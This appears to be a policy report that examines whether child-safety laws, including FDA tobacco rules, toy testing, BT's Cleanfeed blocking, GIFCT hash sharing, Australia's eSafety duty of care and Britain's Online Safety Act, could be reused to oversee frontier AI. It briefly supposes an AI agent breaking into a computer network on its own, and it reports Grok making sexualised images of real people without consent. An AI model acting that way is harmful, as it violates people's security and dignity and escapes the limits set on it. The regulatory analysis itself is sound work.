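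O'Connor called deaths from tobacco one of the country's "most troubling public health problems", but held that the seriousness of a problem cannot expand an agency's powers. An AI regulator could face a similar difficulty if it used a consumer-safety law written for ordinary products. Strong evidence that a frontier model could help kill thousands of people might show only that the law was never meant to cover such a product.

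The decision has affected other agencies too. O'Connor wrote that judges should use common sense about whether Congress would delegate a decision of such "economic and political magnitude" without saying so clearly. The Supreme Court relied on the case in 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, when it limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power over emissions from power stations. That ruling is clear evidence that an agency's defeat over cigarettes could later restrict unrelated regulation. The legal database vLex also lists a dispute over the National Labor Relations Board's powers among the cases citing the appeals court's earlier tobacco ruling, though a citation does not show that the ruling decided the dispute.

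### What Congress kept from the 1996 rule

The Court had found only that the FDA lacked authority, so Congress could fix this by granting that authority, which took nine years. *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* (Redhead and Smith, 2013), a report for Congress, traces the bill's history. It was first introduced after months of talks aimed at balancing the interests of health groups and the tobacco industry. The Senate attached it to a corporate tax bill in 2004, but House negotiators removed it. The House passed a later version in 2008, and the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act became law on 22 June 2009.

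The Act replaced the "safe and effective" test that had led to the FDA's defeat in court. Tobacco rules now have to be appropriate for protecting public health, taking account of people who use tobacco and people who do not. This let the agency restrict a deadly product without having to ban it.

Congress also ordered the FDA to reissue its old rule almost word for word. Senator Edward Kennedy said it made no sense to have the agency "reinvent the wheel", according to FDA's *Regulations Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* (2010). Congress put Kessler's phrase "pediatric disease" into the Act's findings, but it did not revive his legal theory. The Act barred the agency from citing its old justifications as binding precedent, in a clause reproduced in FDA's *Section 102 of the Tobacco Control Act*.

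| Provision of the 1996 rule | Result after the 2009 Act |
|---|---|
| No sales to anyone under 18; photo identification for buyers under 27 | In the 2010 rule |
| At least 20 cigarettes in a pack | In the 2010 rule |
| Vending machines and self-service displays only where minors cannot enter | In the 2010 rule |
| No free samples | In the 2010 rule for cigarettes; Congress allowed samples of smokeless tobacco in some adult-only places |
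| No brand-name sponsorship of events and no branded shirts or caps | In the 2010 rule |
| Black-and-white, text-only advertising where many young people would see it | In the 2010 rule, but federal courts struck it down |
| No outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground | Not in the 2010 rule; the FDA left a blank section for a later version |
| A label calling the product a "Nicotine-Delivery Device" | Not in the 2010 rule; Congress wrote new labelling powers |

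The outdoor advertising ban shows the danger of copying a rule before courts have settled whether it is constitutional. When the Supreme Court struck down the FDA's tobacco rules in 2000, it did not consider whether their advertising limits violated free speech. Massachusetts used the same 1,000-foot distance in its own ban and defended it partly with the FDA's evidence. In 2001 the Court struck down the state's ban for cigars and smokeless tobacco, partly because it would have covered about 90% of greater Boston. California's design code for children's online services has since run into First Amendment problems too.

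The Act also created a tobacco centre inside the FDA, funded entirely by industry fees, which Congress fixed at $712 million a year from 2019 (Sheikh and Green, 2021, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*). Manufacturers need the centre's authorisation before they sell most new products. The Act originally covered cigarettes, roll-your-own and smokeless tobacco, but it let the FDA add other tobacco products by regulation. In 2016 the agency added e-cigarettes, cigars and several others without going back to Congress.

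The FDA concluded, however, that it could not charge e-cigarette makers fees, because Congress had listed the product classes subject to fees and e-cigarettes were not among them. By 2020 about 3.6 million American school students were using e-cigarettes, roughly four times as many as smoked cigarettes. A child-safety law for AI would be easier to extend if it let the regulator add new kinds of system, but the regulator would also need a way to charge the companies that make them.

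### Whether child protection caused the later laws

There is a good case, strongest for labour, that both later laws owed more to changes in the Court and in politics than to the earlier child-protection measures. The encyclopedia entry *Darby Lumber Company, United States v. 312 U.S. 100 (1941)* calls the 1941 ruling "no surprise". The Court had already upheld a federal law on trade unions in 1937, and the four Justices who consistently read Congress's power narrowly had since retired. On this account, the constitutional barrier had in effect gone four years before *Darby* formally removed it, and the Keating-Owen Act played no part in its removal.

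*Hammer* may not have been the only cause of the delay. Samuel (2000), in *Troubled passage*, finds that opposition within the labour movement held up federal law on wages and hours. The Act's supporters also had reason to expect that they would win in 1918. According to the entry *Hammer v. Dagenhart 247 U.S. 251 (1918)*, the Court had consistently upheld similar uses of the commerce power for the previous fifteen years, and the supporters needed only one more vote. The Keating-Owen Act did provide an early test of the argument about Congress's power. Holmes was outvoted in 1918, but Stone's opinion adopted much the same view 23 years later.

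Politics also mattered a great deal to the tobacco law. The Court never reversed its ruling on the FDA's earlier powers. The bill failed in successive Congresses, then passed in 2009, within months of a new president and Congress taking office. By then the companies had accepted many limits on marketing. In 1998 the largest of them settled with 46 states that had sued over the cost of treating smokers, agreeing to pay about $200 billion over 25 years and to stop using cartoons in advertisements.

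But the FDA's failed rule had a much clearer influence on later law than the Keating-Owen Act did. Congress reused the rule's text, its evidence on young smokers and its description of the disease in a new law, so the agency didn't have to repeat the longest rulemaking in its history. The new restrictions on sales to minors took effect exactly one year after the president signed that law.

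## Toy testing laboratories and the blocking of child abuse images

Nobody could reuse the FDA's tobacco rule until Congress passed a new law. Equipment and technical skill might be easier to reuse, because a laboratory or software built for one purpose can often serve another. Two child-protection schemes from the 2000s had opposite results. A 2008 American law made companies send toys and other children's products to outside laboratories for testing, and it still does not require this for adult products. In Britain, the phone and internet company BT began blocking child abuse images in 2004, and in 2011 a court ordered it to use the same system against film piracy.

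### Outside tests for toys

In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China, because the paint contained too much lead. The federal agency responsible for toy safety was the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Its staff and resources had shrunk so much since its creation that many observers doubted it could do its job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*. Congress passed the Act in 2008.

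The Act limits lead to 90 parts per million in the paint on children's products and 100 parts per million in other components a child can reach. It also turned the toy industry's voluntary safety standard into law. A manufacturer or importer must certify that each children's product meets the rules and base the certificate on tests by an outside laboratory that CPSC has accepted.

GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that CPSC relies on an existing international accreditation system to vet these laboratories. Specialist bodies check each laboratory's competence and impartiality at least every five years. Officials told GAO that running their own scheme would have taken a lot of staff and money. By September 2025 CPSC had accepted 702 laboratories, of which 606 were independent and 59 belonged to governments. The other 37 were "firewalled",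 meaning that a manufacturer owns the laboratory but must show that it cannot influence the results. In 2010 CPSC accepted two of Mattel's laboratories, in Thailand and China, on these terms.

Using outside laboratories has not removed the need for a well-staffed regulator. In 2022 CPSC dropped two independent laboratories. One had issued false test reports, and the other had put a different laboratory's address and emblem on hundreds of reports. GAO found that CPSC studies past violations when a firewalled laboratory applies, but not when an independent one does. Information from outsiders prompted 19 of CPSC's 21 investigations of laboratories between 2014 and August 2025. The Act also requires CPSC to review the lead limits every five years, but CPSC has never done so, citing a lack of resources.

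Small manufacturers objected to the cost. For *The repercussions of the Product Safety Improvement Act*, Dimsdale (2010) interviewed Jill Chuckas, who made bibs, balls and nap mats by hand and said the law put up too many hurdles. A laboratory's fee is a much larger share of the price when a business makes only a few dozen of each item. Congress eased some requirements for small-batch makers in 2011. CPSC later reviewed its testing rules and kept them unchanged, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Third-Party Testing and Certification of Children's Products Continued Without Change*.

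The tests have probably made toys safer, though it is hard to say by how much. Murray (2024), who runs the consumer programme at the campaign group PIRG, testified that toys are safer in many ways than they were decades ago. Murray credited the Act, along with regulators, manufacturers, campaigners and better-informed parents.

CPSC's *Third Party Testing* notes that general-use products face different requirements from children's products. A company must still certify any product that a CPSC safety rule covers, but the maker of an adult's mattress, for example, can base the certificate on its own testing. Many other products have no mandatory standard, because the law usually requires CPSC to defer to voluntary standards that industry has largely written.

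Paperwork requirements cover more products than third-party testing requirements do. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, importers of most regulated products, for adults as well as children, must file their certificates electronically from 8 July 2026. This will help inspectors find suspicious shipments, but it does not require anyone to hire a laboratory.

### Cleanfeed and the Newzbin2 ruling

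The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, compiles a list of web addresses that contain images of child sexual abuse. It updates the list twice a day and sends it, encrypted, to internet providers. BT built a system called Cleanfeed to block these addresses after pressure from charities and the government, according to Open Rights Group's *Cleanfeed*.

Cleanfeed works in two stages because many websites can share one server. It first picks out customers' requests to servers that host anything on the list, and lets all other traffic through. It then examines those requests and blocks only the ones for a listed address. BT can therefore block one page without blocking innocent sites on the same server. BT paid a six-figure sum for the system and as much again for renewals and upgrades, according to the High Court judgment in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting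 Ltd & Ors* (Arnold, 2014). Three other large providers had systems for the IWF list by 2006.

The film studios' dispute began with a website called Newzbin. They won a copyright case against the company behind it in 2010, and the site closed. A nearly identical site, Newzbin2, then opened at the same address. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reports that its operators were unknown and seemed to be beyond the courts' reach. The studios then turned to BT. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2011) points out that they asked for the same measures that BT already applied to the IWF list. Their draft order stated that BT would comply if it used Cleanfeed.

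The studios relied on section 97A of Britain's copyright Act, which Parliament added in 2003 to carry out a European directive. The section lets the High Court make an order against an internet provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright. Arnold ruled for the studios in July 2011. According to SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), the final order gave BT 14 days to start blocking.

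Cleanfeed made the order easier to grant. BT could hardly argue that blocking was impossible when it already blocked material every day. BT estimated the cost at £5,000 initially and £100 for each later update, which was small for a company of its size. The order could also be precise because it named a system that both sides understood. Arnold reasoned that the order merely required BT to use an existing technical solution for a different purpose.

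BT objected that the order would force it to monitor its customers generally and would breach the right to free expression. The court rejected both arguments, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Arnold also made BT pay for the blocking, because BT profited from the service the infringers used.

Parliament had passed separate powers for blocking copyright-infringing sites in 2010. Ofcom concluded that they would not be effective, and on 3 August 2011, six days after the Newzbin2 ruling, the government announced that it would not bring them into force. The blocking relied instead on an older, more general law and on equipment that BT already owned.

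### From copyright to luxury watches

Record companies and football's Premier League soon obtained orders too. After Newzbin2, the internet providers stopped opposing applications and negotiated only the wording of the orders, so Arnold decided most applications without a hearing.

Reuse became more expensive as copyright orders multiplied. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a separate system just for these orders. In 2012 BT spent a seven-figure sum on another system, which it also used for parental controls. Like Cleanfeed, the system TalkTalk bought in 2009 began as a child-protection tool, running parental controls, and was later used for copyright orders.

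In 2014 Richemont, the group that owns Cartier and Montblanc, asked the five main providers to block six websites that sold counterfeit goods. Trade mark law had no equivalent of section 97A, so Arnold ordered the blocks under the High Court's general power to grant an injunction where it is "just and convenient", read in the light of European law. Ten years after BT launched Cleanfeed, website blocking was being used for a purpose that Parliament had never specifically provided for.

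In 2018, the Supreme Court unanimously shifted the disputed costs of carrying out blocking orders from providers to trade mark owners, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports. Rights holders can still ask for a block, but it costs them more.

### Fingerprints of abuse images and terrorist videos

In hash matching, software turns a picture into a number, called a hash, from which it is very difficult to recreate the picture. When a user uploads a file, the platform calculates its hash and checks it against a list of hashes of known images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has made hashes of abuse images since 2015. A human assessor views every image before its hash is added to the list, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

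In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist propaganda (Abdollah, 2016, *Tech companies move to target terrorist propaganda online*). Critics had urged them to do this and suggested the programme against child abuse images as a model, according to Space Daily's *Major tech firms team up to curb terrorist content*. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which the same companies set up in 2017, now runs the database. Whereas BT extended the Cleanfeed system itself to piracy, GIFCT copied a technique and built a separate list around it.

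That list has grown in scope as well as size. According to GIFCT (2025), it began with images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, chiefly al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019, the year a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, GIFCT added attackers' footage of their own violence. After a review in 2021, it added manifestos and branded propaganda. By the end of 2024, the database held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so removal is not automatic.

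GIFCT had 33 member platforms by then, and seven more joined in 2025, including Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). An AI company can use the database to recognise a known video when someone uploads it. But a hash only matches a file that somebody has already found, so it cannot catch weapon instructions that a chatbot has just written. Finding out whether a model will produce such instructions requires testing the model, which Britain has moved to permit for child abuse images.

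### Why blocking spread and toy testing did not

Cost explains much of the difference. Once BT had Cleanfeed, blocking another site took about 21 hours of staff time. Toy testing does not get cheaper in this way. CPSC accepts each laboratory only for particular tests, and a laboratory that measures lead in paint may be unable to test whether a heater will catch fire. Extending the duty to heaters would require a mandatory standard, a test method and a fee for every model on sale.

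The film studios also had a legal right to demand the reuse, a strong financial motive and money for lawyers. An unopposed application cost rights holders about £14,000 per website. No one has a comparable right over products for adults. Someone burned by a faulty heater can sue the manufacturer afterwards, but cannot make it hire an outside laboratory beforehand.

A legal right was not essential, though, because nobody had one when the four companies agreed to share hashes of terrorist content. Public pressure was enough for a voluntary scheme that used a familiar technique and left each company free to decide what to remove. Such pressure probably would not have made thousands of manufacturers pay for tests.

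Reuse also depended more on whether the new target resembled the old one technically than on whether the harms were alike. Film piracy and child abuse are very different harms, but blocking software handles both as web addresses. Lead paint and faulty wiring are both consumer safety problems, but testing for them requires different equipment and different experts.

Testing AI models falls somewhere between the two. The same software could send thousands of questions to a chatbot and record its answers in tests for both self-harm and bioweapons, but each subject would need different questions and different people qualified to judge the answers. Outside audits of AI companies are therefore likely to spread more like toy testing than like Cleanfeed, unless a law requires them to cover both kinds of danger.

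### The civil-liberties objection

Civil-liberties groups worry about how easily blocking tools can be reused. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights group, called the Newzbin2 decision "pointless and dangerous" and feared that it would lead to more blocking, according to EDRi's *Copyright industry obtains court injunction against BT to block website*. People accepted Cleanfeed because almost everyone agrees that child abuse images should be blocked. Researchers interviewed by the Oxford Internet Institute noted this worldwide consensus and warned of "mission creep" from child protection to copyright. On this view, once the public has accepted a tool for one purpose, someone else can apply it beyond that purpose without having to justify it again.

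McIntyre (2014), in *Internet blocking law and governance in the United Kingdom*, argues that Cleanfeed is a best case for blocking and does not justify blocking other kinds of content, which is much more problematic. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever posts it, but a film may be on a site with the owner's permission, and a terrorist video may be part of a news report.

The copyright orders had a firmer legal basis than the original scheme for blocking child abuse images. McIntyre points out that the IWF had no express basis in legislation when it took on its blocking role under government pressure. The Newzbin2 order rested on an Act of Parliament, and a judge heard both sides before granting it. Later orders also allow operators of affected websites to ask the court to change or cancel them. The list of abuse images remained separate, so the studios gained the use of BT's equipment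 but no influence over what the IWF listed.

This reply is strong for the first order but weaker for what followed. Once the providers stopped opposing applications, judges rarely heard the case against a block. Rights holders could also add new addresses to an existing order without returning to court. In August 2013 an apparent error in one of the Premier League's notices led BT and Virgin to block the website of the *Radio Times*, a television listings magazine, for four days. Open Rights Group's *Internet Regulation Part I* (2020) reported that 38% of copyright blocks were in error. A right to apply to the court is of little use to a small website owner who doesn't know about the block or can't afford a lawyer.

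The terrorist database has even fewer checks. No court approves its contents, and by the end of 2024 other members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, although nearly all of it agreed with the original label. GIFCT said in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* that during 2025 it would adopt an outside review's recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate.

Anyone who hopes to reuse child-safety tools against frontier AI risks must answer this objection, because Tegmark's plan depends on the same ease of reuse. Legislators could address much of it if the original law stated which other dangers a regulator may use a tool against and who must approve each new use.

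## Australia's eSafety Commissioner: from children to all users to chatbots

A law that Australia passed in November 2026 goes part of the way towards making child-safety law reusable for frontier AI. It lists the harms that online services must guard against, and the September draft let a minister add others after taking advice from the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The office opened in July 2015 as the Children's eSafety Commissioner, with the job of getting bullying of children off social media. Eleven years later, after a series of extensions to its remit, it is preparing to enforce a duty of care on social media, games, apps and AI chatbots for users of every age. Britain's factory inspectors took 45 years to expand from textile mills to almost all manufacturing. However, Australia has given responsibility for frontier AI to another body.

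### From bullied children to every user

The Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act 2015 set up a complaints scheme for cyberbullying and gave the first commissioner power to have the material removed. In 2017 Parliament took the word "Children's" out of the commissioner's title and extended the office's work to all Australians. A year later it added penalties for sharing intimate images without consent. These were small extensions, because an adult victim needs much the same help as a bullied child, from the same platforms.

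The Online Safety Act 2021 broadened the office's powers, allowing it to order the removal of serious abuse aimed at adults. Industry bodies had to draft codes on harmful content for the commissioner to register, and the commissioner could impose a standard if a code was too weak. The office could also make companies report on how they met the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, although meeting the expectations was voluntary. In February 2025 the commissioner issued a penalty of nearly A$1 million to the messaging app Telegram over these reporting rules, according to a briefing from the Parliament of Australia.

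Funding was slow to follow the office's wider remit. The 2023 federal budget raised its base funding from A$10.3 million to A$42.5 million a year. The communications regulator supplies the office's staff. A statutory review in 2024 recommended replacing the single commissioner with a board and recovering costs from industry, as the American tobacco centre does.

Parliament meanwhile kept giving the commissioner more child-safety work. A 2024 law requires some social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Fraser and Griffiths explain in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* that the law left the commissioner to write the guidelines on what those steps are.

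### Chatbots under the old powers

The commissioner used existing legislation to regulate AI. In September 2025 it registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots, which are designed to hold a continuing personal relationship with the user. From March 2026 the codes required chatbot makers to keep sexual and self-harm conversations away from children. In October 2025 the commissioner sent compulsory notices to the companies behind four of these services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children.

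The clearest result came against "nudify" services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. After a formal warning, a British company that ran several of the most popular ones withdrew them from Australia in November 2025.

So a general statute let the regulator act against a technology that hardly existed when Parliament passed the law. But the harms were familiar, and staff who had dealt with sexual images and self-harm content for years could recognise them in a chatbot's replies without training in a new field such as biology.

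Courts have been less willing to uphold the commissioner's orders when they applied abroad. After a 2024 stabbing at a church in Wakeley, a Sydney suburb, the commissioner tried to make X remove footage that Australians could still see by using a VPN. The Federal Court objected that the notice would in effect mean "deciding what users of social media services throughout the world" could see, and thought other countries would probably ignore such an order. According to the Parliament of Australia's briefing, 27% of Australians use a VPN.

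Demands for information have held up better in court. Later in 2024 the same court rejected X's argument that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, the company it had absorbed. This matters for frontier AI because most leading developers are foreign. An Australian regulator can probably make one of them answer questions, but it would struggle to stop a release in California. As remedies, the 2024 review suggested requiring large platforms to keep a presence in Australia and licensing major services.

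### The Digital Duty of Care

The same review recommended a duty of care, and the government committed to one in November 2024. It did not formally respond to the review until April 2026, according to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). It then moved quickly. It published a draft bill on 8 September and closed consultation two weeks later, according to the law firm Mallesons (2026). Parliament passed the bill on 25 November, after a deal with the Greens got it through the Senate by 36 votes to 23.

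The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would have required companies to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase from Britain's 1974 workplace law. The draft explains the phrase in a similar way to the British law. A company weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it, and asks whether the cost is grossly disproportionate. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, and the final law seems to have dropped the phrase. It requires "appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

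Under the draft, everyone in Australia is entitled to protection from "seriously harmful material and conduct", which ranges from child abuse images to the promotion of terrorism. Children get additional protection from pornography, bullying, content that encourages eating disorders, and harmful design features such as endless feeds.

In its risk assessment, a company must identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks", judge how likely and severe each one is, and record how well it expects its countermeasures to work and why. It must repeat the assessment every year and before any change to the service that could create a new risk. The commissioner can demand the document within 30 days. The section on risk assessments leaves the work to the company and does not require an outside audit, but it lets the commissioner set standards and benchmarks for the assessment and add matters that it must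 cover. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the final law kept the annual written assessment.

Chatbots became more prominent as the bill advanced. The draft named services that let people generate material with AI and share it on other platforms. In October the government accepted an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent MP, that added a chatbot harm to the list. It covers material or conduct that both "simulates emotional intimacy" and fosters a child's dependence on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which quotes the wording from the Guardian, points out that the amendment is narrower than the headlines implied. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* makes clear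 that children may still use chatbots.

The Greens obtained two further changes. The deal raised the maximum penalty from the government's proposed A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk of multibillion-dollar fines* (2026), an Associated Press report. It also let people sue a company directly for harm. They must show that the provider breached its duty and that the breach substantially contributed to their loss, and one bad conversation would not be enough to prove a breach, according to Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), which relies on another outlet's reading of the bill.

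The duty and the right to sue start twelve months after the law receives Royal Assent, so late November 2027 at the earliest. In the draft, the new takedown powers start the day after assent. The industry codes, including their chatbot rules, give way to the duty.

### Whether the duty reaches catastrophic risk

Under the September draft, a developer would probably have to take steps to stop its chatbot from giving workable instructions for making a nerve agent. The draft counts as seriously harmful any material that "provides instruction for the commission of a criminal offence", and making a chemical weapon is a crime in Australia. The draft also protects "persons in Australia" and defines harm so that it can fall on people who have never used the service. Its wording therefore covers a user who endangers strangers, which few child-safety laws would be expected to do.

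The same clause would cover instructions for breaking into a computer network. It is less certain to cover an AI agent that broke in on its own, because the draft uses the word "conduct" without specifying whether software can engage in it, and a court would have to decide.

But the clause treats all crimes alike, so nothing requires a company to test more carefully for advice on culturing a pathogen than for advice on shoplifting. The commissioner could change that by using the power to set benchmarks, for example by requiring developers to report how their models score on tests of biological knowledge. The office would then need staff who could choose the tests and judge whether a score was alarming.

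The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) was more cautious about the draft. It accepted that the duty to assess risks could conceivably extend to any type of risk, but thought the narrow definition of a safe online environment would limit the duty in practice. It gave threats to elections, media freedom and fundamental rights as examples. The argument is convincing for these threats, which the list of harms does not mention. It is weaker for weapon instructions, which the list plainly includes, and stronger for loss of control, which is hard to describe as material on a service.

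The scheme does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The duty applies to whoever provides or controls an online service, and a model that helps a laboratory's own engineers is not a service to anyone in Australia. Companies must assess risk before they change a service, but that may still be long after training. The duty also does not cover the theft of model weights, because any harm a thief did with them would not come through the developer's service.

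The minister's power to add harms would not close these gaps, because it applies to "material or conduct" that may cause serious harm, and weak security at a data centre is neither in any ordinary sense. The minister could add a new kind of dangerous chatbot answer, much as the FDA extended its tobacco powers to e-cigarettes, but would need Parliament's help to regulate a training run.

Stopping a release is also difficult. A company does not need permission before releasing a product. If the commissioner reasonably believes that a company is failing in its duty, the draft allows the commissioner to direct it to take specified action, which might include withdrawing a feature. The nearest thing to a ban is a separate power over nudify tools, under which the commissioner can give app stores and search engines 24 hours to remove an app or the links to it. That power applies only if the tool's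 main purpose or main use is making fake nudes. A frontier model that can help with a weapon has thousands of other uses, so legislators who wanted to copy the power would need a different test.

### The free-speech objection and the threat of repeal

Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if the conservative Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador, David Brat, complained that the vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech. He also said the law would burden American companies more than their competitors. Both men's comments come from a report carried by ABC News.

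The objection is a problem for anyone who hopes to extend the law to frontier risks, because an extension would depend on the vagueness the critics dislike. A clause on instructions for any crime covers a bioweapon recipe only because it is broad enough to cover a great deal of harmless writing too. The bill did provide for some exclusions, which the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses in relation to public health, the public interest and religion. A separate, narrower clause on weapons that can kill many people would be easier to defend than the general one, and might survive a change of government.

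If the duty begins in late 2027 and the Liberals win in 2028, the commissioner may have had only months to enforce it, which makes the threat more serious. The office itself would be harder to abolish, because it has lasted through governments of both parties since 2015.

### The AI Safety Institute and the missing link

Australia was working on a general AI law at the same time. In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would have required developers to assess whether a system complied before deploying it. Two months later a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses that would include general-purpose models such as chatbots. In December 2025 the government set the guardrails aside in its National AI Plan and relied on existing laws instead.

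The plan did include A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government asked the institute to test advanced models, watch for new risks and advise ministers and regulators. It announced the institute as a source of expertise, not a regulator, and gave it no power to demand models from developers or fine those who refused. The eSafety Commissioner answers to a different minister, in the communications portfolio.

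Two proposals began within months of each other in late 2024, and the one presented as child protection became law. That fits Tegmark's claim that child-safety laws are easier to pass. It is weak evidence for Leicht's fear that a narrow law uses up support for a broad one, because the guardrails already had opponents. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, urged a pause on them in August 2025, more than a year before the duty of care passed.

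Under this division, the institute has tests for dangerous capabilities but cannot compel companies to take them. The commissioner can compel answers and seek very large fines, but has spent a decade on abuse, sexual images and self-harm. The government has said that the institute will work with regulators, and sharing test results would be an obvious start, but the September draft does not require it. The minister must ask the commissioner for advice before adding a new harm, but need not ask the institute, even if the harm is a chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious.

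## Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom and the AI Security Institute

Britain divides the work much as Australia does. Ofcom, the broadcasting and telephone regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 and can demand documents from technology companies and fine them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government's technology department, tests frontier models but depends on developers for access.

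In 2026 Parliament passed two measures relevant to overseeing frontier AI. One lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots it does not yet cover. The other lets them authorise outsiders to test whether AI models can make child abuse images. Such testing would otherwise be a crime.

### From risk assessment to court order

Parliament turned Woods and Perrin's single duty of care into several narrower ones. Some protect all users from illegal content, including terrorist material. Others protect children from content that is legal for adults, such as pornography. More than 100,000 companies must comply, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*.

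Since March 2025, each company has had to assess the risk that its service will expose people to illegal content or help someone commit a serious offence. Since July 2025, it has needed a second assessment if children are likely to use the service. It must also update the illegal content assessment before making any significant change, as the law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026).

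The company then has to reduce the risks it has found. Ofcom writes codes of practice that list suitable measures, and a company that follows the codes meets its legal duty. Ofcom finalised the latest additions in November, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). Large platforms would have to search public posts for abuse images not previously catalogued. The measures take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

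Ofcom can check what a company says about itself by sending it a legally binding request for information. In September 2026 it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for failing to answer such a request (Ofcom, 2026). Section 104 of the Act also lets Ofcom bring in a "skilled person", an outside expert who reports on a company's compliance at the company's expense. This comes close to the independent audits that Brundage wants for frontier developers, although Ofcom orders a report only when it sees a need.

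If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think a company has broken the rules, it issues a provisional notice, hears the company's reply and then decides. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. The Act does not require a company to get a licence or Ofcom's consent before launching a product.

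### Thirty-one fines, two payers

Ofcom's enforcement grew quickly in 2026. In January Katten counted six fines and investigations into more than 90 platforms. By October Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. The October figures come from a letter to a House of Lords committee by Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

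Many of these cases concern pornography sites without proper age checks. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs 18 such sites, £1 million, plus £50,000 for ignoring information requests (Ofcom, 2025). A month earlier it had fined a nudify site £50,000, also over age checks (Ofcom, 2025).

Griffiths attributes the unpaid fines to the companies Ofcom tackled first. Most were small and based overseas, and some had deliberately arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. Larger firms usually have assets in Britain that bailiffs can seize. The collection record is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with OpenAI or Google, which have a lot to lose in Britain.

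The limits on court orders would matter more for frontier AI. Ofcom can start the process only while a company is still breaking the rules, and it cannot act in advance against a site that has withdrawn from Britain but could easily return. An interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths asked the committee to consider changing all of this, and suggested giving Ofcom a new power to require urgent action from a company without first going to court.

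That last suggestion is the most useful for frontier oversight. A regulator that learned a chatbot was helping people plan attacks could not wait months for a judge. Ofcom reached the idea through its experience with pornography sites, and Tegmark would expect child-safety enforcement to help in this way. But it is only a suggestion, and the power would apply only to services that the Act already covers.

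### Grok, Novi and the chatbots outside the Act

In January 2026 people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people, including children, and sharing them on the social network X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Among other things, it asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images before it introduced or changed the Grok feature. Ofcom's researchers planned to test Grok on X themselves in February and March, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026).

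On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service had created illegal images. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) had already explained this limit. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

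Even when a chatbot is covered, most of the Act's duties apply only to answers that users share or that come from a search. An image that Grok made for one person was therefore outside the rules on illegal content until it was posted on X. Similarly, instructions for making a poison could be covered if the chatbot found them on the web, but not if it had learned them in training and told only one user.

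The X investigation was still open in October, after nine months, and Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision. It had identified some pornography on X that was visible to accounts that had not proved their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the children's part of the case without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. The case therefore now rests on duties that protect all users, although it began amid alarm about children. Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters.

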